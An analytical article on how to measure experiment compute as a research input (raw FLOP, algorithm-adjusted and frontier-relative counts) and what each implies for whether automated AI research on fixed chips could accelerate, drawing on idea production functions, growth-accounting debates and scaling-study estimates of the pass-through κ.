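# Raw and algorithm-adjusted experiment compute as measures of AI research input

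## Research input, research output and the returns to research

AI research uses two scarce inputs, researchers' time and computing power for experiments, to develop better methods of building AI systems. Economists want to know how much extra progress a laboratory makes when it increases both, and whether the gain is large enough for AI systems to speed up their own improvement once they do the research. The answer depends on how economists measure the inputs. Researchers are fairly simple to count, but computing power is harder to measure because better algorithms may let a laboratory run two hundred experiments this year on the chips that ran a hundred last year. Economists can count the physical operations the chips perform, scale that count up by the improvement in algorithms, or measure it relative to the size of the largest current models. The choice can affect whether they expect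 automated AI research with a fixed stock of chips to accelerate or stall.

### Where the computing power goes

The physical unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip. Training compute is what a laboratory uses for the final run that produces a model for release. Inference compute is what it uses to run finished models for customers or its own staff. Experiment compute, written *K*, covers small and medium-scale trial runs, tests of an idea before it is used in a large run, and models that are never released.

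Final training runs, though well known, account for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, against $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs behind released models. To estimate how much went to other research, Epoch AI took the total from press reports of investor documents and subtracted the cost of the final runs, which it estimated one by one. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With every figure at the top of its range, the run would have cost about $1.2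 billion, still under a quarter of the total, so final runs would probably remain a minority of spending even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 were far too low. The total is less certain because it includes projections for the last quarter of 2024 and Epoch AI's own guess about how OpenAI spread research costs over several years.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The remainder includes the generation of synthetic training data, which is inference, as well as experiments. The figures are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and chips sit idle more during experiments, between runs and after failed jobs. If final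 runs used the hardware twice as efficiently as everything else, a tenth of the spending would be about 18 percent of the FLOP. The roughly nine tenths of OpenAI's spending outside final runs is therefore better treated as an upper bound on its experiment share than as an estimate.

Newer figures are larger and less detailed. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's IPO filing that at least 66 percent of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The estimate doesn't separate the three.

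OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. Because this compute is used to do researchers' work, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the compute that runs automated researchers and separates it from experiment compute.

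### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The usual measure of research output is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is the inverse of the training compute that a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a model to a certain test score from 10²⁴ FLOP this year to 5 × 10²³ FLOP next year, *A* doubles. A laboratory that still uses 10²⁴ FLOP next year then gets a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the laboratory also triples its chips, its effective compute rises to six times this year's level.

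In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019, the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. They also estimated that effective training compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, which matches a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute multiplied by a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

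Nobody can rerun every old method at the full scale of today's language models, so *A* is usually a residual, the part of the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Any error in the other terms therefore becomes an error in *A*. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a threefold to a tenfold gain per year, depending on the author and on whether the estimate covers only pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) or all of training.

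Multiplying the two factors makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In an extreme version of this bias towards large scale, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is training compute. A laboratory with a fixed *T* would then gain from better algorithms, which raise *A*, only until *A* caught up with *T*. However, laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up and looked for them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different ones.

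### The idea production function

To connect input and output, economists borrow a model that Charles Jones built in 1995 for innovation in the whole economy. Let *R* be the research input index, a single number that combines research labor and experiment compute, and let $g_A$ be the growth rate of *A*. Then

$$g_A = \theta \, A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda},$$

where θ is a constant that sets the units.

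The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when a laboratory adds research input while the state of knowledge stays the same. At λ = 1, doubling the input doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles the pace, because people duplicate each other's work or wait on the same results. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* grows. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. At β = 0, that growth rate doesn't depend on *A*. Some papers write the same equation in terms of the absolute improvement per year, $\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$. Since the growth rate is $\dot{A}/A$, their φ equals 1 − β.

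Estimating λ and β separately takes good data on how progress responds to swings in effort, which hardly anyone has. Their ratio is easier. Take logarithms of both sides of the equation:

$$\log g_A = \log\theta - \beta \log A + \lambda \log R.$$

Under steady growth the left side does not change over time, so the two moving terms on the right must cancel, and $\beta g_A = \lambda g_R$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of the research input. Hence

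$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

This is the returns to research: how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

Computer chips give a sense of the size of *r*. Hernandez and Brown cite a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over about forty years, density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. Although ideas got harder to find, each doubling of research effort still produced several doublings of density, which puts *r* close to 5.

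The shortcut holds only while growth is steady. When progress is speeding up, $g_A/g_R$ is below the true λ/β because output has not yet caught up with the larger input. A hundredfold jump in one kind of research compute within six months would break the steady-growth assumption. The ratio also doesn't show how quickly progress responds to a change in input. A field with λ = β = 1 and a field with λ = β = ½ both have *r* = 1, but a sudden doubling of research input doubles the pace of progress in the first field and raises it by only 41 percent in the second.

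### Labor and compute in one number

Researchers are measured by headcount and experiments in FLOP, so combining them into *R* requires weights. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth rate of *R* as the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending.

Suppose a laboratory spends $70 million on experiment compute and $30 million on researchers, and would gain nothing by moving a dollar from one to the other. The last dollar spent on each then buys the same amount of research. One percent more compute costs $700,000 and one percent more staff costs $300,000, so the extra compute must add 7/3 as much research as the extra staff. By convention, one percent more of both adds one percent to *R* (if the true effect on progress is smaller, λ accounts for the difference), so the weights are 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for staff. If compute quadruples in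 a year and staff doubles, *R* grows by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 doublings. If *A* quadruples over the same year, *r* is 2/1.7, or about 1.2.

The little available evidence roughly supports the 70–30 split. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Subtracting final training runs at the rates Denain and Wu found leaves compute at about 70 percent of the remaining spending at each company. The staff figures include salespeople and managers as well as researchers, which lowers the compute share, but the compute figures still include synthetic data, which raises it.

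Laboratories may not divide their spending so that the last dollar on salaries and the last dollar on compute yield the same return. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has. A laboratory in that position would move money from salaries to chips if it could buy chips today, so compute's share of its budget understates what compute is worth to it. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such mistakes by treating budget shares as the firm's belief about what each input contributes.

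Budget weights describe the effect of small changes around the present mix of inputs. Forecasts of automated research involve much larger changes, such as a thousand times more labor on the same chips, so they require assuming a full formula for research input *R*. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas form, which uses the budget weights as constant exponents. In the running example, $R = K^{0.7}L^{0.3}$, where *L* is research labor. With *K* fixed, a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies research input by $1000^{0.3}$, or about 8.

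The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, drops the assumption that the weights never move:

$$R = \left(0.7\,K^{\rho} + 0.3\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory changes its ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by one percent. Compute and labor are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. A Cobb-Douglas production function has σ = 1.

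If labor again rises a thousandfold from *K* = *L* = 1 while compute stays fixed, research input grows about 104-fold at σ = 2 but only 43 percent at σ = 0.5. In the second case, even a millionfold increase in labor would add almost nothing more, because the additional researchers would lack the compute they need. Economists call this ceiling a compute bottleneck. The formulas give almost identical results for a one percent change in staff, so ordinary budget data cannot show which is correct.

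### When the output becomes an input

A high *r* did not make chip design run away, because chips do not do the research on chips. AI systems might do the research on AI. Suppose they take over all of the researchers' work, and suppose that research input then rises in proportion to *A*, since better algorithms give the laboratory more or better automated researchers on the same hardware. Putting *A* in place of *R* in the idea production function leaves

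$$g_A = \theta A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

Whether progress speeds up or slows down now depends on whether λ exceeds β, or equivalently whether *r* exceeds 1. With λ = 1 and β = ½, so that *r* = 2, each doubling of *A* takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. This acceleration is self-sustaining because it continues without added chips or people. With λ = 1 and β = 2, so that *r* = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though machines do all the work.

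The weak assumption is that research input keeps pace with *A*. Better algorithms increase the number of automated researchers, but *R* also depends on experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas weights above, with experiment compute fixed, doubling *A* doubles labor but raises *R* by only 0.3 of a doubling. The threshold for *r* therefore rises from 1 to 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If σ is below 1, no value of *r* would sustain the acceleration forever, because *R* has an upper limit while ideas keep getting harder to find.

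Cunningham and colleagues give a general form of the condition, in which *r* times the percentage gain in research input from a one percent gain in *A* must exceed 1. Their rough calibration puts this product at about 0.6. The calibration accepts the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, although Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. They also expect that the feedback is getting stronger.

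The analysis so far holds experiment compute fixed in FLOP. But many experiments are themselves small training runs, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model may also halve the compute needed to test an idea. The same chips could then run twice as many such experiments, and a laboratory with fixed hardware could run more of them as algorithms improved. If *A* also reduces the compute that experiments need, should it count as part of the research input?

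## Three ways to count experiment compute

Whether *A* belongs in the research input depends on what counts as one experiment. A laboratory with *K* FLOP for experiments can run *K*/*q* of them, where *q* is the number of FLOP one experiment uses. The disagreement is over how *q* changes as algorithms improve and models grow.

### What counts as one experiment

Under the raw measure, each experiment uses a fixed number of FLOP, *q*. The number of experiments is therefore proportional to compute, *K*, so *K* itself can serve as the measure.

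The adjusted measure treats an experiment as a run that reaches a fixed capability, such as training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Better algorithms make such a run cheaper, though perhaps by less than they cut the cost of training the largest models. The pass-through, κ, is the share of algorithmic progress, in log terms, that makes experiments cheaper:

$$q = \frac{q_0}{A^{\kappa}}, \qquad \text{number of experiments} = \frac{A^{\kappa}K}{q_0},$$

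where $q_0$ is the cost of an experiment when *A* = 1. If *A* rises tenfold and the cost of a typical experiment falls by a factor of about 3.2, κ is ½, because 3.2 is roughly the square root of 10. At κ = 1, experiments get cheaper as fast as *A* rises, and the measure is the effective compute of the experiment budget, *AK*. At κ = 0, it is the same as the raw measure.

The frontier-relative measure counts experiments that each use a fixed fraction of the compute of a frontier training run, the run that produced a laboratory's largest current model. If the frontier run uses *T* FLOP and each experiment uses 1 percent of that, a laboratory with *K* FLOP for experiments can run 100*K*/*T* of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this measure alongside the raw one. They worry that the raw measure treats the compute a researcher needs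 as independent of the size of the models under study. Researchers who want to test ideas near the frontier need larger runs as frontier models grow.

These counts can move in opposite directions over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency about threefold, and the compute of notable training runs four- to fivefold. If a laboratory's experiment compute grows as fast as world capacity, then in one year the raw measure rises 3.3-fold and the fully adjusted measure about tenfold, while the frontier-relative measure falls by between a sixth and a third. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different years, but that mismatch is far too small to explain the gap.

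### A tenfold gain on fixed chips

A hypothetical laboratory has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for experiments, and a frontier training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Each experiment uses 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1 percent of the frontier run, so the laboratory can do 500 a year by any of the counts. Then *A* rises tenfold while the chips stay the same.

| Measure | Experiments before | After, if the laboratory trains a stronger model | After, if it retrains the old model more cheaply |
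|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Adjusted, κ = ½ | 500 | about 1,580 | about 1,580 |
| Adjusted, κ = 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Frontier-relative | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

The raw count stays at 500 because the chips perform no more operations than before. The fully adjusted count rises to 5,000 because a run now needs 10²³ FLOP to reach the old capability.

The frontier-relative count depends on how much compute the laboratory uses for its next large run. If it uses 10²⁶ FLOP again, it gets a model that would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP with the old algorithms. One percent of the run is still 10²⁴ FLOP, so the laboratory can still run 500 experiments of that size. Each experiment now produces a better model than before, but the frontier model has improved by the same factor.

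Whitfill and Wu make this point in a footnote. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the experiments and the effective compute of the frontier run in the same proportion, so *A* cancels:

$$\frac{A\,K}{A\,T} = \frac{K}{T}.$$

The cancellation holds only if the two proportions are equal. If small runs gain less from new algorithms than large ones do, a laboratory that wants to keep its test models at 1 percent of the frontier model's *effective* compute has to use more FLOP on each of them. With κ = ½, the tenfold gain would raise the FLOP needed for each experiment about 3.2-fold, reducing the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory could run to about 158.

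### Freezing the frontier

However, the laboratory does not have to train a stronger model. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that doubling algorithmic efficiency allows twice as many experiments if the capability of the models in them stays fixed. He has also answered the cancellation argument by saying that a laboratory can freeze the frontier, which means training models of the same capability with less compute for each.

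In the example, the laboratory would retrain its old frontier model for 10²⁵ FLOP. An experiment at one percent of that compute takes 10²³ FLOP, so the experiment budget covers 5,000 runs. The 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP saved on the large run would cover another 900. *A* no longer cancels because the effective compute of the experiment budget grows while that of the frontier run stays constant.

Laboratories already do some of this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly offered the same performance as its predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at higher speed and lower cost. It also describes a mixed strategy, in which a laboratory uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut training time to a third and increase the model's effective compute tenfold. On the same chips, the shorter run uses a third of the raw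 compute, so the frontier-relative count would triple. That count would rise 30-fold under a full freeze and stay flat if the whole gain went into a stronger model.

A freeze lets the laboratory run more experiments and more copies of its automated researchers. The number of extra copies depends on how quickly the cost of running a model falls, which may not match the fall in training cost. In *Appendix*, a note on how algorithmic improvement translates into research labor, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that doubling frontier training efficiency is about as hard as cutting the cost of running a model of fixed capability 2.4-fold. That corresponds to an exponent of 1.25 (2^1.25 ≈ 2.4), and he considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible.

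During the freeze, the automated researchers become more numerous but no smarter, and the laboratory has no better model to sell. It could catch up later. If *A* rose a thousandfold during the freeze, a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model that once needed 10²⁹. But the laboratory would have developed its algorithms on much weaker models. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, and the same problem could easily arise over a thousandfold jump in effective compute. A cautious laboratory would raise the frontier in steps and test its methods at each one, losing some of the extra experiments each time.

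### Learning about large models from small runs

Whitfill and Wu's full formula for the number of near-frontier experiments has one more term:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}.$$

The factor *x*, which is at least 1, measures how much a laboratory gains by extrapolating from small runs. Suppose *K* equals *T*. If researchers can learn about frontier models only from full-size runs, they can run one experiment, and *x* = 1. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, they can run 1,000 experiments, and *x* = 1,000. In the example above, each experiment was 1 percent the size of the frontier run, so *x* was 100.

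A large *x* sounds like good news for a laboratory short of chips. But if *x* is constant, it affects neither Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how well labor can replace compute nor their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\log E = \log x + \log K - \log T.$$

A constant log *x* affects the level of *E* but not changes in *E*. Whether *x* is 100 or 1,000, doubling *K* doubles the number of experiments and doubling *T* halves it. Today's pace of progress already reflects today's *x*, so *x* can speed up research in future only if it rises.

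For the same reason, some large errors don't affect the frontier-relative measure. For 2024, Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI's research compute was one third of its training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies a research-to-training spending ratio of about nine to one. That is 27 times higher, probably because the "training" in the press report includes many runs that Epoch AI would count as experiments. If the error were the same every year, it would act like a constant *x* and not affect the measure, but whether it was the same is unknown. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu apply the one-third ratio to every company and every year, which in effect assumes a constant number of frontier experiments. They warn that their frontier-relative estimate could therefore be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

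If *x* rises over time, the frontier-relative measure can reduce to either of the others. If *x* grows in proportion to *T*, so that a run of a given number of FLOP stays equally informative as frontier models grow, *T* cancels and *E* is proportional to *K*, as in the raw measure. If *x* grows in proportion to $A^{\kappa}T$, *E* is proportional to $A^{\kappa}K$, as in the adjusted measure. The choice between the measures therefore depends largely on the empirical question of how quickly the smallest informative experiment shrinks relative to the frontier run.

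The evidence on this is thin. The Forethought report on automated AI research points out that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This suggests that *x* was large for those properties, but it doesn't show that *x* was growing. Predicting how well a known method will perform at a larger scale is also easier than finding out which of two new methods will perform better there, and most algorithm research involves the second task.

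### Arguments for and against each measure

**Raw compute.** Laboratories buy FLOP at a market price, and outsiders can estimate the quantity from chip counts without knowing anything about algorithms. A defender of the raw measure, which Cunningham and colleagues use, could also argue that the term $A^{-\beta}$ in the idea production function already accounts for better algorithms reducing the compute that experiments need. On this view, those savings make β smaller than it would otherwise be, so the input needs no separate adjustment.

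This defense works when labor and compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. Replacing *K* with $A^{\kappa}K$ in $K^{0.7}L^{0.3}$ multiplies it by $A^{0.7\kappa}$, which an economist can move out of *R* and merge with $A^{-\beta}$. The defense fails when labor and compute are complements. Fixed experiment compute then caps *R*, and no value of β can describe a cap that rises as experiments need less compute. Davidson's argument in the Forethought note on bottlenecks applies fully here, because the supposedly fixed input is no longer fixed.

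Whitfill and Wu's own raw model has this difficulty. They multiply inference compute by *A* to calculate how many automated researchers a laboratory can run, but they leave experiment compute in plain FLOP. In their model, an algorithmic discovery therefore reduces the compute needed to run a researcher but not the compute needed for its experiments. That would be reasonable if experiments needed a fixed number of operations, or if algorithmic progress helped finished models but not test runs. Neither assumption is an obvious default, so the raw measure is a doubtful guide to fixed-chip scenarios in which compute is the scarce complement.

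**Adjusted compute.** The argument for adjusting starts with the claim that researchers care about what a model can do, however many operations it took to train. For example, research on making models better at using software tools requires a model that can use them at all, and better algorithms make it possible to train one with less compute. If algorithms ever allow a laptop to train a model of GPT-3's size, as in a scenario from Forethought's report, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

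The argument requires the savings to reach experiments as well as final runs. Greenblatt's *Appendix* distinguishes experiments that run an existing model, or train it further, for a fixed number of steps from experiments that train a model from scratch. If the existing model stays at a fixed distance in effective compute from the laboratory's automated researchers, the compute needed for the first kind falls in line with the compute needed to run the researchers. Greenblatt expects the compute needed for the second kind to fall by less, so these experiments would have to become smaller and smaller relative to the frontier. A laboratory that does both would have a κ between those of the two kinds.

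His distinction also answers the worry that automated AI researchers would each have almost no compute for experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends 20 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 80 percent on experiments. Each researcher then has four times as much compute for its experiments as for its own thinking. If running a researcher comes to need a tenth of the compute and the laboratory runs ten times as many, the experiment FLOP available to each fall to a tenth. But if each experiment also needs a tenth of the compute, every researcher can run as many experiments as before. The worry remains for training runs from scratch, unless the laboratory uses the efficiency gain to run the same number of smarter researchers on the same compute.

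If algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones, κ would stay below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in *A* might come from scaling up a few innovations that help more as training compute grows.

Even at κ = 1, the adjusted measure has a second problem, because it assumes that an experiment at a fixed capability stays as useful as it ever was. A laboratory could run a huge number of GPT-3-sized experiments on today's chips, but the ten-thousandth might teach it very little about improving a far stronger model. Forethought's report raises a version of this problem against its own case for rapid progress. While computing power was growing, researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale. On fixed hardware they would keep searching at the same scale, where diminishing returns might be much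 steeper than in the historical record. The adjusted measure can account for this with a higher β, but then a β estimated from the years of growing compute is too low for forecasting progress on fixed hardware. This seems to be the measure's most serious weakness, because such forecasts are its main use.

**Compute relative to the frontier.** This measure assumes that laboratories do research to improve their next large model, and that results from a much smaller model may not carry over. If the smallest useful experiment is always about the same fraction of the frontier run, every useful experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. And if laboratories use their efficiency gains to train stronger models, those gains do not relieve the shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimate that labor and compute are substitutes under the raw measure but complements under the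 frontier-relative one.

Davidson objects to this argument in the Forethought note. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If such experiments were a true bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

The history is evidence against a hard limit, in which each advance requires a fixed number of near-frontier runs, but it is weaker evidence against a softer constraint. The relevant ratio is the one within each laboratory, and a company that increased its spending on a frontier model from $1 million to $100 million could also have increased its experiment budget a hundredfold, leaving the ratio unchanged. Laboratories also hired many more researchers over the decade, and they may have become better at extrapolating from small runs.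 Either change could have hidden the effect of scarcer large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute at all, which the frontier-relative measure assumes.

A more basic objection to the frontier-relative count is that it depends on the laboratory's strategy as well as the technology of research. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory in the example could raise its count from 500 to 5,000 by retraining its old model instead of building a better one. The count can still be the right measure for a company that must keep releasing stronger models to compete, but a forecast that uses it needs to state what the company does with its efficiency gains. The claim that near-frontier experiments are fixed because chips are fixed omits that assumption.

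### Better machines as capital or as productivity

Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s about ordinary machines. If a factory replaces ten looms with ten better ones at the same price and produces twice as much cloth, the improvement could be counted either as more capital or as higher productivity from the same capital. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches tried to count improvements in the quality of machines and workers as additional input. In their figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965, input growth explained about half of output growth before their corrections and nearly all of it afterwards, which left almost nothing to attribute to productivity.

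Edward Denison replied in 1969 that the corrections went too far. He particularly criticized an adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines, and Jorgenson and Griliches later scaled it back. Denison also preferred to measure capital by what it cost to produce. By that measure, a better loom that costs the same to make counts as the same amount of capital, and the extra cloth counts as the result of an advance in knowledge.

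Charles Hulten took up the dispute in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital* (1992). In his accounting, if better machines count as more capital for the firms that use them, they must also count as more output for the firms that build them. Using data on American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983, he attributed about a fifth of the otherwise unexplained growth in quality-adjusted output to improvements built into new machines.

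Counting compute in FLOP adjusts hardware for quality, as Jorgenson and Griliches would. A chip that performs three times as many operations counts as three chips, even if it costs no more to make. Whitfill and Wu make the same adjustment to prices by calculating them per FLOP instead of per chip. The raw measure adjusts only for hardware quality and counts better algorithms as productivity growth, much as Denison would have done. The adjusted measure also corrects for the quality of the software that runs on the chips.

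An economist can judge a loom's quality from its price or specifications without first measuring how much more productive textile firms have become. For experiment compute, however, the quality index is *A*, which is also the output that research is supposed to explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare *A* to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs leave unexplained. Multiplying *K* by *A* puts that residual back among the inputs. With the budget weight of 0.7 on compute and κ = 1, a tenfold rise in *A* increases the research input index about fivefold, even if the laboratory buys no chips and hires nobody. Estimating the returns as $g_A/g_R$ then puts algorithmic progress in both the numerator and the denominator.

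## How far algorithmic progress makes experiments cheaper

How much of *A* belongs in the research input depends on κ, the pass-through from algorithmic progress to the cost of experiments. No direct measurement of κ seems to exist. A rough estimate needs two figures for the same period, the efficiency gain in runs the size of an experiment and the gain in the largest runs:

$$\kappa = \frac{\log(\text{efficiency gain at the size of an experiment})}{\log(\text{efficiency gain at the frontier})}$$

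The published studies give gains at different scales but not κ, so the values below are calculations from their figures.

### Small runs have gained less than large ones

The most useful evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team inferred from hundreds of published language models that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

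The researchers began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a score for errors in predicting text. The test model was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. The modern optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older one. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17.

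These savings overlap, so multiplying published improvements together overstates how much less compute small runs now need. Four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 gave a 1.33-fold gain when combined, but multiplying their separate estimates predicts 3.55-fold. Moving from the LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave a measured gain of 7.9-fold, against a predicted 21.7-fold.

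Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the loss *L* at each level of training compute *C* with a power law:

$$L = 1.9 + a\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a version without the post-2017 changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute cuts the rest of the loss by 19 percent in the modern Transformer and 14 percent in the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The post-2017 changes saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

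To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, they extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the frontier for 2023. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a factor of 3.7, which they calculated from published formulas. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 taken from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

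### From efficiency gains to κ

Cunningham and colleagues attribute to this work annual growth rates of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If experiments are small, these rates give κ = ln 1.5 / ln 2.5, or about 0.44.

The current version of the paper doesn't contain those two rates. They match gains of 75.8-fold and 22,000-fold over eleven years, so the 2.5 probably comes from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the experiments were meant to explain. The 75.8 is the measured 7.9-fold gain multiplied by literature estimates for mixture-of-experts (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers, which split text into units (1.6). The 3,360-fold total leaves out data and tokenizers. If they are left out at both scales, the gains are 16-fold and 3,360-fold and κ is 0.34; including them at both scales raises the gains to 75.8-fold and about 16,000-fold, and κ to 0.45. The value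 of 0.44 therefore holds up fairly well, although it came from a mismatched pair of rates.

The extrapolation is a bigger worry. Epoch AI objects that the curves are based on runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP but are extended about five orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 percent larger or smaller while holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The frontier gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. With a small-scale gain of about 16-fold, κ would be 0.45 at the low end of that range and 0.26 at the high end.

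All of these values are for an experiment of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can finish in seconds. Serious experiments at a frontier laboratory are much larger. Between 10¹⁵ FLOP and the 2023 frontier, the total gain grows by a factor of about 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, and interpolating along that trend gives κ for larger experiments.

| Size of the experiment (FLOP) | Efficiency gain over the LSTM | κ |
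|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | about 16-fold | 0.34 |
| 10¹⁸ | about 150-fold | 0.62 |
| 10²⁰ | about 680-fold | 0.80 |
| 1.3 × 10²² (the 2023 frontier) | 3,360-fold | 1 |

An experiment at about 1 percent of the frontier run would therefore have received most of the gain. The 10¹⁸ row agrees with Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which gives a 155-fold gain for compute held at that level. The notes also give a 21,400-fold gain at the frontier by 2025, probably from an earlier version of the same fits. Together, the two gains imply a κ of 0.51. For an experiment of a given size, κ falls as the frontier moves further away.

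Another weakness of the table, for forecasts with fixed chips, is that it counts gains over the LSTM. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as compute grew, even in years without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over those is a constant factor of 2.

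With fixed chips, this automatic part of the growth in *A* would stop, and *A* would grow only through new discoveries. Among the discoveries after 2017 in their data, Chinchilla scaling gives a 3.7-fold gain in large runs only, and the others together give a 2.6-fold gain in runs of any size. That puts κ at about 0.42 for experiments too small to benefit from Chinchilla scaling. This figure is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one innovation, but it gives no reason to expect full pass-through.

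### Algorithms that need large runs

Cunningham and colleagues compare two models of capability, which give opposite values of κ. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*. Suppose *A* is 10, and a laboratory wants a test model with a capability of 100 and a frontier model with a capability of 10,000, in arbitrary units. The test run needs 10 units of compute and the frontier run needs 1,000. If *A* rises to 100, they need 1 and 100. Both runs need a tenth as much compute as before, so κ is 1.

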